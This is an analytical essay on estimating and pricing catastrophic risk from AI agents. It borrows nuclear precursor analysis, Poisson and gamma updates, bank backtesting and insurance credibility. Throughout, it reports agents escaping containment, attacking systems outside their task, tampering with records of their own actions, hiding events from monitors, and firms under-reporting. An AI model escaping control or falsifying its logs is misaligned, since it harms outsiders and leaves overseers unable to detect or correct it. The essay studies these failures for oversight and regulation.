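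Simulated targets avoid the danger to outsiders, and they let a developer test two models under the same conditions. Suppose that, with the safeguards switched off, a newer model attacks simulated targets outside its task in 30% of runs and an older model does so in 6%. (These numbers are invented.)

The fivefold ratio between the two models is probably more useful than either percentage. Test conditions are artificial, but if they inflate both rates by the same factor, the ratio is still right. A forecast based on the older model's behavior would then need a rate of unsanctioned attacks five times as high for the newer model. The ratio could be too high or too low if test conditions affect the models differently, for example if the newer model is better at recognizing a simulation, or if its safeguards work better when they are on.

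### Adjusting for safeguards that were switched off

To use a test rate in a forecast for ordinary use, an analyst has to account for what was missing from the test. In simplified form,

rate in use = rate in tests × share of attempts that the missing safeguards would let through × adjustment for different tasks

Pinsent Masons lists some of the factors that AISI thought might have contributed to its incident. AISI had disabled some of the developers' cybersecurity safeguards and provided internet access, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Each factor could have raised the incident rate.

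OpenAI has measured a safeguard effect of this kind in preliminary experiments. Running its models with the instructions and software that customers' agents get reduced their likelihood of compromising infrastructure outside their task by up to 100 times or more. Dividing AISI's 8% by 100 gives about 1 in 1,200 runs. This only illustrates the calculation, because the factor of 100 comes from different tests and from a developer with an interest in reporting a large effect.

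The estimated rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In OpenAI's hacking tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their unauthorized message board, so a given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. If unsanctioned actions followed the same pattern, and unsolvable tasks made up only 2% of ordinary work, the overall rate would fall nearly sixfold, from 1 in 1,200 runs to about 1 in 7,000.

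Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent. But an agent good enough to break out of a test environment may also be good at getting past the missing safeguards, in which case the factor of 100 is too generous for the agents that matter most. Tests can also exaggerate the risk, because agents that believe their targets are fictional may attack systems they would leave alone if they knew the targets were real.

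When the forecast concerns the tests themselves, an analyst doesn't need to adjust for missing safeguards. OpenAI's research work often runs without the safeguards that customers get, so their absence is normal there. The NRC likewise counts a generator as unavailable if it is disassembled when outside power fails. In the AISI incident, containment was absent on purpose, so its failure probability is 1. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, the fourth day of the tests, and stopped them. If that counts as detection in time, an analyst would score the episode at 1 in 10,000.

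A company's charge should therefore depend on two rates, one for customers' use and one for internal tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If so, tests could account for much of the total risk even though they are a small part of agent activity.

### Catastrophes that give no partial warning

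Some catastrophes may happen without any precursor. For example, a small group might use an AI system to plan an attack and succeed on its first attempt. If each such plot gets past every barrier with probability p, the chance that the first catastrophe comes before any failed plot is also p. For an agent in the invented model, p is 1 in 100,000, so many failed paths would almost certainly come first. For a plot that faces one weak barrier, p might be 1 in 2, and there would be no warning half the time.

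Failed plots may leave no usable record. A plotter who gives up doesn't report it, and police may keep a foiled plot secret. An AI company's filters record blocked requests, but most people who trigger them aren't plotting anything. Like routine reactor trips, blocked requests are numerous, and their scores come almost entirely from the risk model.

This seriously limits what precursors can test, but the other precursors are still useful. Suppose a forecast of 3 in 10,000 a year consists of 1 in 10,000 from escaped agents and 2 in 10,000 from misuse plots. If the record shows that the first part is five times too low, the corrected total is 7 in 10,000. Multiplying the whole forecast by five would give 15 in 10,000, which the evidence doesn't support. Similarly, a year without escapes doesn't justify lowering the estimate for misuse plots.

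If AI systems hide their failures, the incident record can omit events that occurred. Reactor faults can also stay hidden for decades, as at Point Beach, but a pump does not deliberately conceal its condition from the people who test it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false entries. The false entries they found were small experiments and were meant to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different sets of records, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering.

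AISI's tests also showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. If agents get better at hiding, the number of recorded escapes can fall while the danger grows. Suppose a company's agents escape 10 times in one year and its staff notice 9 of the escapes. The next year the agents escape 40 times, but the staff notice only 8. A charge based on recorded escapes would go down even though the actual number had quadrupled.

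Developers can find some hidden events later by searching old logs, as Anthropic did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants for outside researchers, including complete records and the ability to search training data for similar incidents. Such searches would also show how many events the developer had missed at the time. These searches work only if the logs are accurate, so developers need copies that no agent can change.

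Developers could also stage escapes to measure how much their monitoring misses. If staff stage 50 and the monitoring catches 40, it misses about 20%, and analysts can estimate the true count by dividing the recorded count by 0.8. The correction will be too small if real agents hide better than staged ones, and the agents that hide best are probably the most dangerous. Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack, partly because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and partly because companies could play down what they find.

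## How many events it takes to change an estimate

A few serious events can show within a year that an estimate of AI risk is too low. Showing that an estimate is too high takes a much longer period without such events, and AI systems change long before that period ends. The fourth premise, that enough evidence arrives before the systems change, therefore holds better for raising an estimate than for lowering one.

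### The chance of a false alarm

In the invented model with four barriers, a company's agents exceed their scope 10 times a year, and containment and outside detection both fail in 1 case out of 100. The company can therefore expect 0.1 such double failures a year. If they occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is

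m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where m is the expected number. With m = 0.1, the chance of three or more in one year is about 1 in 6,500. A regulator who saw three would have good reason to doubt the model. Acting on fewer events would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

| Double failures in one year | Chance if the model's rate of 0.1 is right | Chance if the true rate is 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
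| 1 or more | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 0.015% | 8% |

A regulator who waits for three events in a year before acting will rarely raise a false alarm, but will miss a tenfold error in 92% of years. False alarms add up across companies. Suppose the regulator watches 20 companies for ten years and the model is right about all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 61% if the regulator acts on two events in a year, and 3% if the regulator waits for three.

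In its report for 2024, the NRC tested nine groups of precursors for a ten-year trend and found one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). If nine independent groups had no trend, at least one would reach that level about 37% of the time. The NRC's groups overlap, so the exact figure is different, but a single borderline result among nine is weak evidence of a real trend.

The 1 in 6,500 figure also depends on the events being independent. If one contractor's mistake caused all three, they count as one event. Under the model, the chance of at least one event in a year is 9.5%, so seeing one is no reason to doubt the model.

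### The gamma-Poisson update

A test like this can cast doubt on an estimate, but it doesn't supply a new one. The gamma-Poisson update does. The analyst first writes the forecast as if it were a record of a events in b years, so that the forecast rate is a/b. Statisticians call this starting point the prior. The analyst then adds the real record of x events in T years:

new rate = (a + x) / (b + T)

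The name comes from the two distributions involved. A gamma distribution describes how uncertain the rate is, and a Poisson distribution describes how many events a given rate produces.

Suppose the forecast of 0.1 double failures a year is given the same weight as observing 0.5 events in 5 years. This prior has a wide 95% range, from 0.0001 to 0.5 a year. Three events in one year raise the expected rate to 3.5/6, or 0.58 a year, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 1.3. One year without events lowers the expected rate only to 0.5/6, or 0.083, and ten such years lower it to 0.5/15, or 0.033.

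The estimate rises faster than it falls because years without events are common at both low and fairly high rates. At 0.1 events a year, 90% of years have no events, and at 1 event a year, 37% have none. A year without events is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate, while a year with three events is about 400 times as likely at the higher rate.

The size of the change depends on b, the prior's weight. All three priors in the table start from a rate of 0.1 a year.

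| Prior | After three events in one year | After one clean year | After ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 events in 1 year | 1.55 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 events in 5 years | 0.58 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 5 events in 50 years | 0.16 | 0.098 | 0.083 |

With the heaviest prior, three events that should almost never happen raise the estimate by little more than half. Overconfident experts can therefore produce an estimate that later evidence barely corrects. A very light prior lets the estimate change too easily, since ten years without an event would cut it to one-eleventh.

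Reactor analysts can use the records of other plants to decide how much weight to give a prior estimate. A training example from the NRC starts with an industry prior of 1.58 losses of outside power in 43.96 years, or about 0.036 a year. The plant in question has had one loss in 9.2 years, or about 0.11 a year. Adding its record to the prior gives 2.58 losses in 53.16 years, or about 0.049 a year, which is much closer to the industry's rate than to the plant's own. AI forecasts have no comparable industry record, so the weight would have to come from the experts' stated uncertainty.

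### The two barriers that stay untested

The last two barriers in the invented model, what the agent reaches (1 in 100) and the emergency response (1 in 10), together reduce the estimate by a factor of 1,000. Raising the rate of double failures from 0.1 to 0.58 raises the annual probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 5.8 in 10,000, but only if the factor of 1,000 is right.

Three double failures provide almost no information about the estimate that 1 in 100 of them reaches a dangerous system. Suppose that estimate carries as much weight as having observed 100 double failures, one of which reached a dangerous system. If none of the three new events does, the estimate only falls to 1 in 103. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 double failures without a dangerous case to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100. At 0.58 double failures a year, that would take more than 500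 years. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the probability of catastrophe is ten times higher, but most likely none of the three events would reach a dangerous system in that case either.

Companies can test the emergency response with drills, and they can examine in advance which dangerous systems an agent could reach. Both would add evidence that operating events are unlikely to supply.

### When old evidence loses its value

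So far, every year of the record has counted equally. If the systems change, an event from five years ago says less about today's risk than one from last month. A simple way to allow for this is to give evidence a half-life h, so that evidence of age t has the weight

2^(−t/h)

These weights add up to h/ln 2 over an infinitely long record, where h is the half-life. With a half-life of six months, the whole record counts as only 0.5/0.693, or 0.72, years of fresh evidence. If it contains no events, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about 4 a year, which is about 40 times the model's estimate.

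| Half-life of the evidence | Most that an endless record can be worth | Rates that a clean record excludes | Lowest estimate it can produce from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.72 years | Above 4.2 a year | 0.087 |
| 12 months | 1.4 years | Above 2.1 a year | 0.078 |
| 24 months | 2.9 years | Above 1.0 a year | 0.063 |
| 10 years | 14 years | Above 0.21 a year | 0.026 |

The last column uses the prior of 0.5 events in 5 years and discounts the company's record but not the prior. With a six-month half-life, a company's estimate could not fall below 0.087 events per year, even if it never had a double failure.

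Statisticians have several methods for discounting old data. In 1989 Andrew Harvey and Cristiano Fernandes described a model for counts that shrinks both a and b by the same factor before each new period. This leaves the estimated rate unchanged but makes it less certain. In the AI example this is dangerous because it discounts the forecast along with the old data. With a six-month half-life, three clean years would lower the estimate to about 0.01, compared with 0.063 without discounting, even though the evidence would be weaker.

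The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, lets the analyst discount old data without discounting the forecast. For counts, the analyst multiplies the old events and the old exposure by a number between 0 and 1. For example, a forecast might carry the same weight as 0.5 double failures in 5 years. If three double failures occurred in one year under the previous model, and that year counts at 25%, the estimated rate is (0.5 + 0.75)/(5 + 0.25), or about 0.24 per year. Keeping the forecast at full weight makes sense only if experts renew it as the systems change.

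A gradual discount may also fit AI poorly, because a developer can replace a model in a day. An analyst could instead look for the dates when the risk changed and give less weight to everything before them. To find such dates in their deepfake study, Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different averages or trends. They concluded that such algorithms are not enough on their own to judge risk, and they used the results to inform experts. For AI agents, the release dates of new models would be obvious dates to check first.

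### How fast reactors and AI agents change

Six months is an assumption, but not an extreme one for AI agents. Cotra's comparison of the Hugging Face attack with earlier cheating covered only six months, and OpenAI changed its safeguards during and after the tests. Evidence from spring 2026 therefore describes agents and safeguards that had both changed by autumn.

Reactors keep their main components for decades, but their estimated risk also changed quickly after Three Mile Island. The precursor estimate fell fourteenfold from 1969–1979 to 1980–1981, or fourfold without the three worst events. If the whole fall took place between the accident and the middle of the later period, the estimate halved about every five and a half months, or every ten months without those events. Luck may explain part of either fall, and the estimate did not keep falling that fast.

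In 1981, an analyst who gave both periods equal weight per reactor-year would have estimated about 18 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, eleven times the newer figure of 1.6. Precursors occurred at a rate of about 0.4 per reactor-year in both periods, but Sattison reports that the later ones were less serious. A gamma-Poisson update based on the number of precursors would have left the estimate almost unchanged, so an analyst needs to update the rate of severe events separately.

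The NRC skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 in its series and returned to them more than ten years later. It sent the draft results to the owner of a plant in Illinois in a letter, *Events Applicable to Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2* (1996). The NRC warned that later changes in design, procedures and operation might have made such events much less likely, or even impossible, and it presented the work as mainly historical.

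One of the Zion events shows why an analyst can't simply discard old evidence after a repair. In April 1982, silt that had built up for years jammed two valves, which cut off cooling water to two of the three auxiliary feedwater pumps at the second reactor. The valves worked again after staff cleaned them, but the pumps still relied on the same water system. The event's value as evidence in 1996 would have depended on whether the plant had since changed that arrangement or its maintenance.

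Slow reporting further reduces the value of evidence. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. With a six-month half-life, evidence loses almost half its value in that time. If every report took that long, an endless record with no events would count as 0.38 years of fresh evidence and would rule out only rates above about 8 a year. Abraham and colleagues corrected for the delay by nowcasting, or estimating how many recent events had not yet been reported. A legal deadline works better, since evidence loses only about 5% of its value within California's 15-day limit.

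### Pooling developers

Ten developers with the same rate produce as much evidence in one year as a single developer does in ten. One clean year at all ten would lower the estimate from 0.1 to 0.033. But discounting older evidence limits how much can accumulate, even with pooling. With a six-month half-life, an endless clean record at ten developers counts as 7.2 company-years and excludes only rates above 0.42 a year. Excluding rates above 0.1 would take about 42 independent developers with the same rate.

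Developers are unlikely to be equally safe. Suppose nine of the ten have 0.01 double failures a year and the tenth has 0.91. The average is 0.1, so the pooled estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but it is ten times too high for nine developers and about nine times too low for the tenth.

Reactor analysts have faced this trade-off since the 1980s. Sattison writes that a model too specific to one plant leaves too little operating data, while a model too generic limits what analysts can learn from the data. In the mid-1980s, the precursor program grouped the plants into seven classes, each containing plants that responded similarly to the same disturbances. Analysts could group AI developers by the kind of test environment they use and treat a shared contractor as a common cause.

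Even within a class, one plant can be unusual. The 1982–83 analyses used failure data from reactors across the country, and the NRC cautioned that their scores could not be rigorously tied to the reactor where an event happened. Zion had three events in under six months in which two of a reactor's three available emergency generators were out of action. In all three, one generator had a problem with its turbocharger or turbocharger oil supply.

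A compromise is to base the prior on the other developers' records and then update it with each developer's own, as in the NRC's example of the plant that lost outside power. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The more the developers differ, the more each developer's own events count relative to the prior. With only a handful of developers, however, there would be little data on how much they differ.

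### Counting agent-hours

Agent-hours are a better measure of exposure than years when use is growing. Suppose a company runs four times as many agent-hours as the forecast assumed. The model then predicts 0.4 double failures in the year instead of 0.1, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 130 rather than 1 in 6,500. Someone who counts only years would greatly overstate the evidence against the model.

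The analyst measures T in units of the hours originally forecast for a year, so T is 4. With three events, the updated estimate is 3.5/9, or 0.39 double failures per unit. That is lower than the earlier 0.58, but the company now runs four units a year, so it can expect about 1.6 double failures annually.

Growth in use doesn't solve the problem of old evidence. If agent-hours double every six months, all the hours so far equal only 0.72 years at today's level of use. If the evidence also loses half its value every six months, those hours count as only 0.36 years. A record with no events would then rule out only rates above about 8 events a year at today's level of use. More hours narrow the uncertainty about risk per hour, but the total risk grows with the hours.

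### Scoring weaker events

The invented model predicts ten cases a year in which agents exceed their scope, so an error in that rate would soon be visible. If the model were right, the chance of 20 or more cases in a year would be only about 0.3%. The same ten cases also test containment. Suppose the model's containment failure rate of 1 in 10 is based on evidence equivalent to one failure in ten trials. If containment fails in 3 of the ten cases, the new estimate is 4 failures in 20 trials, or 1 in 5, which doubles the estimated risk even though no double failure has occurred.

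Reactor data show that counting lower-scoring events eventually adds little to the total risk. Of the 63 precursors that Sattison lists for 1985, 23 scored below 1 in a million. Those 23 add up to at most 8 in a million, while the highest single event scored at least 1 in 100. More than a third of the events therefore contributed less than 0.1% of the risk. From the 1987 report onward, the program left events below 1 in a million out of its main results.

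### Safeguards that outlast a model

Some evidence from earlier AI models still applies to a new one. A developer may keep the same test environments, monitoring staff and shutdown procedure through several models, and their records could count toward the new model's risk estimate, each with a different weight.

Suppose staff find containment wrongly configured in 5 of 1,000 tests. If the staff and their checks stay the same, all 1,000 tests still help estimate how often that mistake will happen with the next model. Suppose also that the old model never broke out of a correctly configured environment in 1,000 independent tests. For that model, the 3/n rule excludes breakout rates above 0.3% per test. A more capable model might find a way out that the old one missed, so an analyst might count each of those tests as only a tenth of a test. The 1,000 tests then count as 100, and the rule excludes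 only rates above 3% for the new model.

The weight given to a record matters as much as the record. A developer would prefer a high weight if its history is clean and a low one if it is bad, so an analyst should set the weights before a new model's results arrive and apply them equally to good and bad records. The developer can replace much of this judgment with evidence by running the new model in the old environment against simulated targets. If 1,000 new, independent tests produce no breakout, the 0.3% limit is restored without any assumption about how similar the two models are.

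## Changing a charge when the record disagrees with the forecast

Bank regulators already raise a bank's charge when its forecast of its own risk proves too low, and insurers adjust premiums to each customer's losses. Similar rules could change an AI company's charge after a single bad year. It is harder to satisfy the fifth premise, that tying money to the record does not make the record less reliable. This is most likely to hold where outsiders can see most of the events, and least likely where the company being charged decides what to report.

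### How bank regulators correct a forecast

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital (its own money) to absorb losses. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, an international standard, a bank can calculate part of this requirement with its own risk model. Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. In backtesting, supervisors compare these forecasts with the bank's results over 250 trading days, or about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is called an exception.

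An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The actual number determines a multiplier for the capital that the model calculates.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% |
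| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% |

If the model calculates $100 million, the bank must hold $150 million in the green zone and $200 million in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank from using the model.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of the increases. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results followed a normal distribution, the forecast would have to be about 13% higher to cover 99%, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70.

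The guidance also explains that there are three zones because no single cut-off reliably accepts accurate models and rejects inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 97% of those inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, supervisors are therefore supposed to ask the bank for more information before they act.

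Two details of the rule would suit AI records. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing its records. The bank must also explain every exception in writing.

The test shares a weakness with precursor counts. It treats a loss $1 above the forecast the same as a loss $1 billion above it, so it measures how often the bank's losses exceed the forecast but gives little information about a crash that could ruin the bank.

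Banks can also avoid exceptions by setting their loss forecasts too high. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were only two. Financial incentives had not distorted the record of losses, which banks' accountants check for other reasons, but the forecasts were no longer honest estimates.

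### The banking rule applied to AI agents

The Basel guidance explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model would produce that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%.

In the invented model with four barriers, a company can expect 0.1 double failures a year. A double failure occurs when an agent escapes containment and outside detection also fails. Under the recipe, the amber zone starts at one double failure and the red zone at three. The chance of a false alarm is 9.5% a year, close to the 10.8% for banks, but the test is much weaker. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the company will stay in the green zone in 82% of years, compared with 44% for a bank. The company would need 25 years to reach the 2.5 expected events that a bank has in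 one year.

The rule works better for the first step on the path. The model's forecast is that agents will exceed their scope 10 times a year, so the amber zone would start at 15 events and the red zone at 24. The chance of a false alarm would be about 8%, and a doubling of the true rate would go unnoticed only about 10% of the time. But this count tests only how often agents exceed their scope, not whether the barriers hold.

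The Basel multipliers would be far too small for AI. The highest is a third above the lowest, because a bank whose model has four times too many exceptions needs to raise its forecast by only about a third. In the AI model, four times too many double failures mean four times the risk. Under the Basel scale, a company whose charge should rise from $1 million to $10 million would pay $1.33 million.

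### Weighing a company's own record

Insurers have a method for larger corrections. In experience rating, an insurer adjusts a customer's premium to that customer's own claims. The insurer can't rely on those claims alone, because a small firm may have none for years and then two in a month. It therefore combines them with the average for similar firms:

new rate = Z × the firm's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

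Z is the credibility of the firm's record, a number between 0 and 1. A common formula is

Z = T / (T + K)

where T is the firm's exposure and K shows how much exposure the average is worth. K is large when the firms in a group are much alike, since differences between their records are then mostly luck.

If the forecast replaces the average and K is 5 years, this gives the same result as the gamma-Poisson update. One year of records has a credibility of 1/6, so three double failures in that year raise the rate from the forecast of 0.1 a year to 1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 0.1, or 0.58 a year.

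Under an older actuarial rule, the charge would hardly change. Actuaries traditionally gave a record full credibility only if it was large enough to have 1,082 expected claims, because chance then moves the count by more than 5% only one time in ten. For smaller records, the expected number of claims is divided by 1,082, and Z is the square root of the result. With 0.1 expected double failures, Z is just under 1%, so three double failures would raise the charge from $1 million to only $1.28 million, even though that result should occur about once in 6,500 years. The rule suits car insurance, where an insurer sees thousands of crashes.

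### A bad year and a clean year

The table applies the formula with K = 5 to the invented company, whose charge starts at $1 million a year.

| Double failures in a year | Chance if the forecast is right | Zone | Next year's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | Green | $0.83 million |
| 1 | 9.0% | Amber | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | Amber | $4.2 million |
| 3 | 0.015% | Red | $5.8 million |

If the forecast is right, the charges in the last column average $1 million, so the rule neither overcharges nor undercharges over many companies or years. A rule that raised the charge after a failure but never lowered it after a clean year would collect $1.15 million on average. A regulator might accept that bias, because an AI company's clean record soon loses its value as evidence when its systems change.

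In the amber zone, the regulator could follow the banking rule and ask for an explanation before it raises the charge. If a contractor's mistake caused the single failure and the company has ended the contract, the failure is weaker evidence about next year. The regulator should apply the same standard to years without failures, since the company may have run its agents less.

### Later charges, back bills and refunds

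Suppose the company paid $1 million for a year in which it had three double failures. The new estimate suggests it should have paid $5.8 million.

The simplest response is to raise the next charge, which gives the company a reason to fix the problem. However, nobody collects the missing $4.8 million for the past year, and a company that shuts down pays nothing more. The higher charge also applies to whatever model the company runs next, even if that model is safer.

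A back bill would collect the $4.8 million. Companies that knew in advance they might receive one would gain less from arguing for a low forecast. But the amount would be very uncertain, because the 95% range for the company's rate runs from 0.14 to 1.3 double failures a year, so the right bill could be anything from $0.4 million to $12 million. A company that had paid what the official forecast required could also fairly object to a back bill.

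American nuclear insurance bills reactor operators after an accident, but not after a near miss. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes a policy that covers each site for up to $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the maximum contribution at $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so a full contribution would take about six and a half years.

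Back bills also work only if companies can pay them. NEIL, a company that insures nuclear plants against damage, can bill its members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses. According to AM Best, a credit rating agency, NEIL has never used this power, and it requires members to have an investment-grade rating or provide collateral. Some AI developers are young companies with large debts, so a regulator would need similar security from them.

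Insurers can also lower a charge afterward by refunding part of it. The nuclear liability insurers' Industry Credit Rating Plan puts part of each premium into a reserve and, about ten years later, returns whatever the industry's losses have not used up. American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* lists the first "reserve premium refund" just after an increase in the policy limit to $74 million. McClure, in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, dates that increase to January 1966, about ten years after the insurers formed their pools.

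Such a plan would not work for a catastrophe charge. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the forecast, 99% of decades will still pass without one. The regulator would almost always return the money, and the refund would not show that the charge had been too high. The reserve also would not cover much of the damage. At $10 million a year, ten years of charges would total $100 million, or 1% of the damage from a $10 billion catastrophe.

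Refunds make more sense for a deposit. The company could pay its $1 million charge and deposit another $5 million as security for a back bill. It would get the deposit back if the record did not justify a bill. The regulator would have to hold the deposit long enough for hidden events to come to light, which took about three months for some of Anthropic's breaches and about 30 years for the flaw at Point Beach.

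### What an inspection finding costs a reactor operator

An inspection finding costs operators money, although the NRC does not charge them by precursor score. A White finding leads to an extra inspection, a Yellow finding to a broader one and a Red finding to a review of much of the plant's management. The NRC bills operators for these inspections at roughly $300 an hour. It doesn't normally add a fine unless the case involves something worse, such as deliberate wrongdoing or actual harm.

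The table compares the NRC's bill with the expected loss, which is the score multiplied by the $100 billion that Wheatley and colleagues use as the average cost of an accident. The hours are invented, but they reflect how much the inspections differ in size.

| Finding | Assumed hours of inspection | NRC's bill | Expected loss for that range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | $12,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
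| Yellow | 200 | $60,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Red | 3,000 | $900,000 | $10 million or more |

The operator's own costs are usually much larger than the bill. The operator has to investigate the cause, prepare for the inspectors and make repairs, and a closed plant earns nothing. After workers found a corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002, the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million, and the operator paid another $28 million to settle a criminal investigation. Repairs and replacement power cost roughly $600 million.

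The event's score of 6 in 1,000 implies an expected loss of $600 million. The repair costs matched that figure by coincidence, since nobody set them by the score. The fine was less than 1% of that amount. The case shows that a near miss can be very expensive without a special penalty if the operator has to stop operating until it fixes the fault.

McClure describes a clause in the nuclear property policy that let an insurer suspend coverage immediately if its inspector found dangerous equipment and the operator refused to take it out of service. If an AI company's test environment is known to be open, halting testing would be quicker than raising the charge and would not require anyone to agree on a score.

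### Penalties for lucky escapes

Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, argue that industries should penalize severe precursors in which only luck prevented an accident. Otherwise, managers mistake luck for skill, become overconfident and let safety decline. One of their examples is the Fukushima Daini plant, which kept one outside power line after the 2011 tsunami while its neighbor Daiichi lost them all. They ask whether Daini was better or just luckier.

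Sornette and colleagues do not say how large the penalty should be, but it could be set using a precursor score. In the invented model, a double failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion catastrophe, so the company would pay $10 million for each one. At the forecast rate of 0.1 a year, that averages $1 million a year, the same as the ordinary charge. If the true rate is ten times the forecast, the company automatically pays ten times as much. The regulator has to estimate how likely a double failure is to lead to a catastrophe and how much damage the catastrophe would do, but not how often double failures happen.

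The penalty would have to replace the ordinary charge for that path, or the company would pay twice for the same risk. It should also apply at only one stage. If the regulator also charged for every escape and every attempt, it would repeat the mistake of adding up scores from several stages of one path.

One objection is that too much money would depend on a disputed score. For the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would pay ten times as much under the higher score as under the lower one. Another objection is that a penalty can come too late. Sornette and colleagues note that the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 had a similar malfunction the day before, which an extra pilot in the cockpit helped to correct. A quick report to the right people might have made a difference overnight, which no penalty could have done.

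Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a version for the courts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would order the developer to compensate the victim and pay punitive damages. The punitive damages would reflect the expected cost of catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for or insure. Weil would allow them without the malice or recklessness that American courts usually require.

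Suppose an escaped agent does $200,000 of damage in an event that scores 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is again $10 million, or 50 times the victim's loss. If only one such event in five led to a judgment, the court would have to award $50 million to make the developer pay the full expected cost on average.

American courts would probably reduce such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example, nine times the compensation is $1.8 million, less than a fifth of the expected loss. A legislature could create a separate charge exempt from this limit, but it would need an agency to calculate the scores.

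The proposal also depends on a victim who knows about the harm and sues. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed the breach. If a company finds its containment switched off but no agent has taken advantage of it, there is no victim to bring a suit, even though the fault could score 9 in 100,000.

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, comes closer to linking a charge to the incident record. He would make AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one, and require them to insure that liability. He expects insurers to build risk models and monitor the companies they cover. An insurer could raise a developer's premium after a near miss, but Trout leaves the pricing to insurers and does not specify how much one event should add.

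### What payment does to reporting

All these rules give a company a reason to hide events. In the earlier table, one double failure raises the next charge from $0.83 million to $2.5 million, so reporting it costs about $1.67 million. Call this extra charge C, and suppose that an inspector would find a hidden event with probability d. The company would then owe C plus a penalty F for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper for the company only if

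F > C × (1 − d) / d

| Chance that an inspector finds a hidden event | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | $15 million |
| 20% | $6.7 million |
| 50% | $1.7 million |
| 90% | $0.19 million |

Reactors are near the bottom of this table. Sattison attributes the almost complete reporting of reactor events to severe penalties and to the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at every plant and can easily detect a missing report. Reactor operators also pay no fixed charge for each report. Their record shows that inspectors can enforce reporting, but not that operators would keep reporting events if they were charged $1.67 million for each one.

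Aviation shows how pilots respond to different consequences of reporting. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compares two American systems for reporting near collisions. A pilot who reports one to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can be punished on the basis of that report. A pilot who reports the same event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages, receives limited immunity. The FAA can still act against the pilot but cannot suspend their license. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations.

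Tamuz found that the number of reports in such systems rises and falls with the incentives to report. Some pilots send only a few facts, apparently only to gain protection, while others describe dangers in detail even though they broke no rule and gain nothing. A change in the count is therefore poor evidence of a change in safety. If recorded escapes fell by half after a regulator introduced an AI charge, the regulator would not know whether companies had prevented escapes or stopped reporting them.

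People can also avoid a report without lying. Air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. Hospital staff often leave errors unreported because they fear punishment or lack time. An AI company could avoid a report by deciding that an agent's attempt to reach an outside computer was within its authorized scope.

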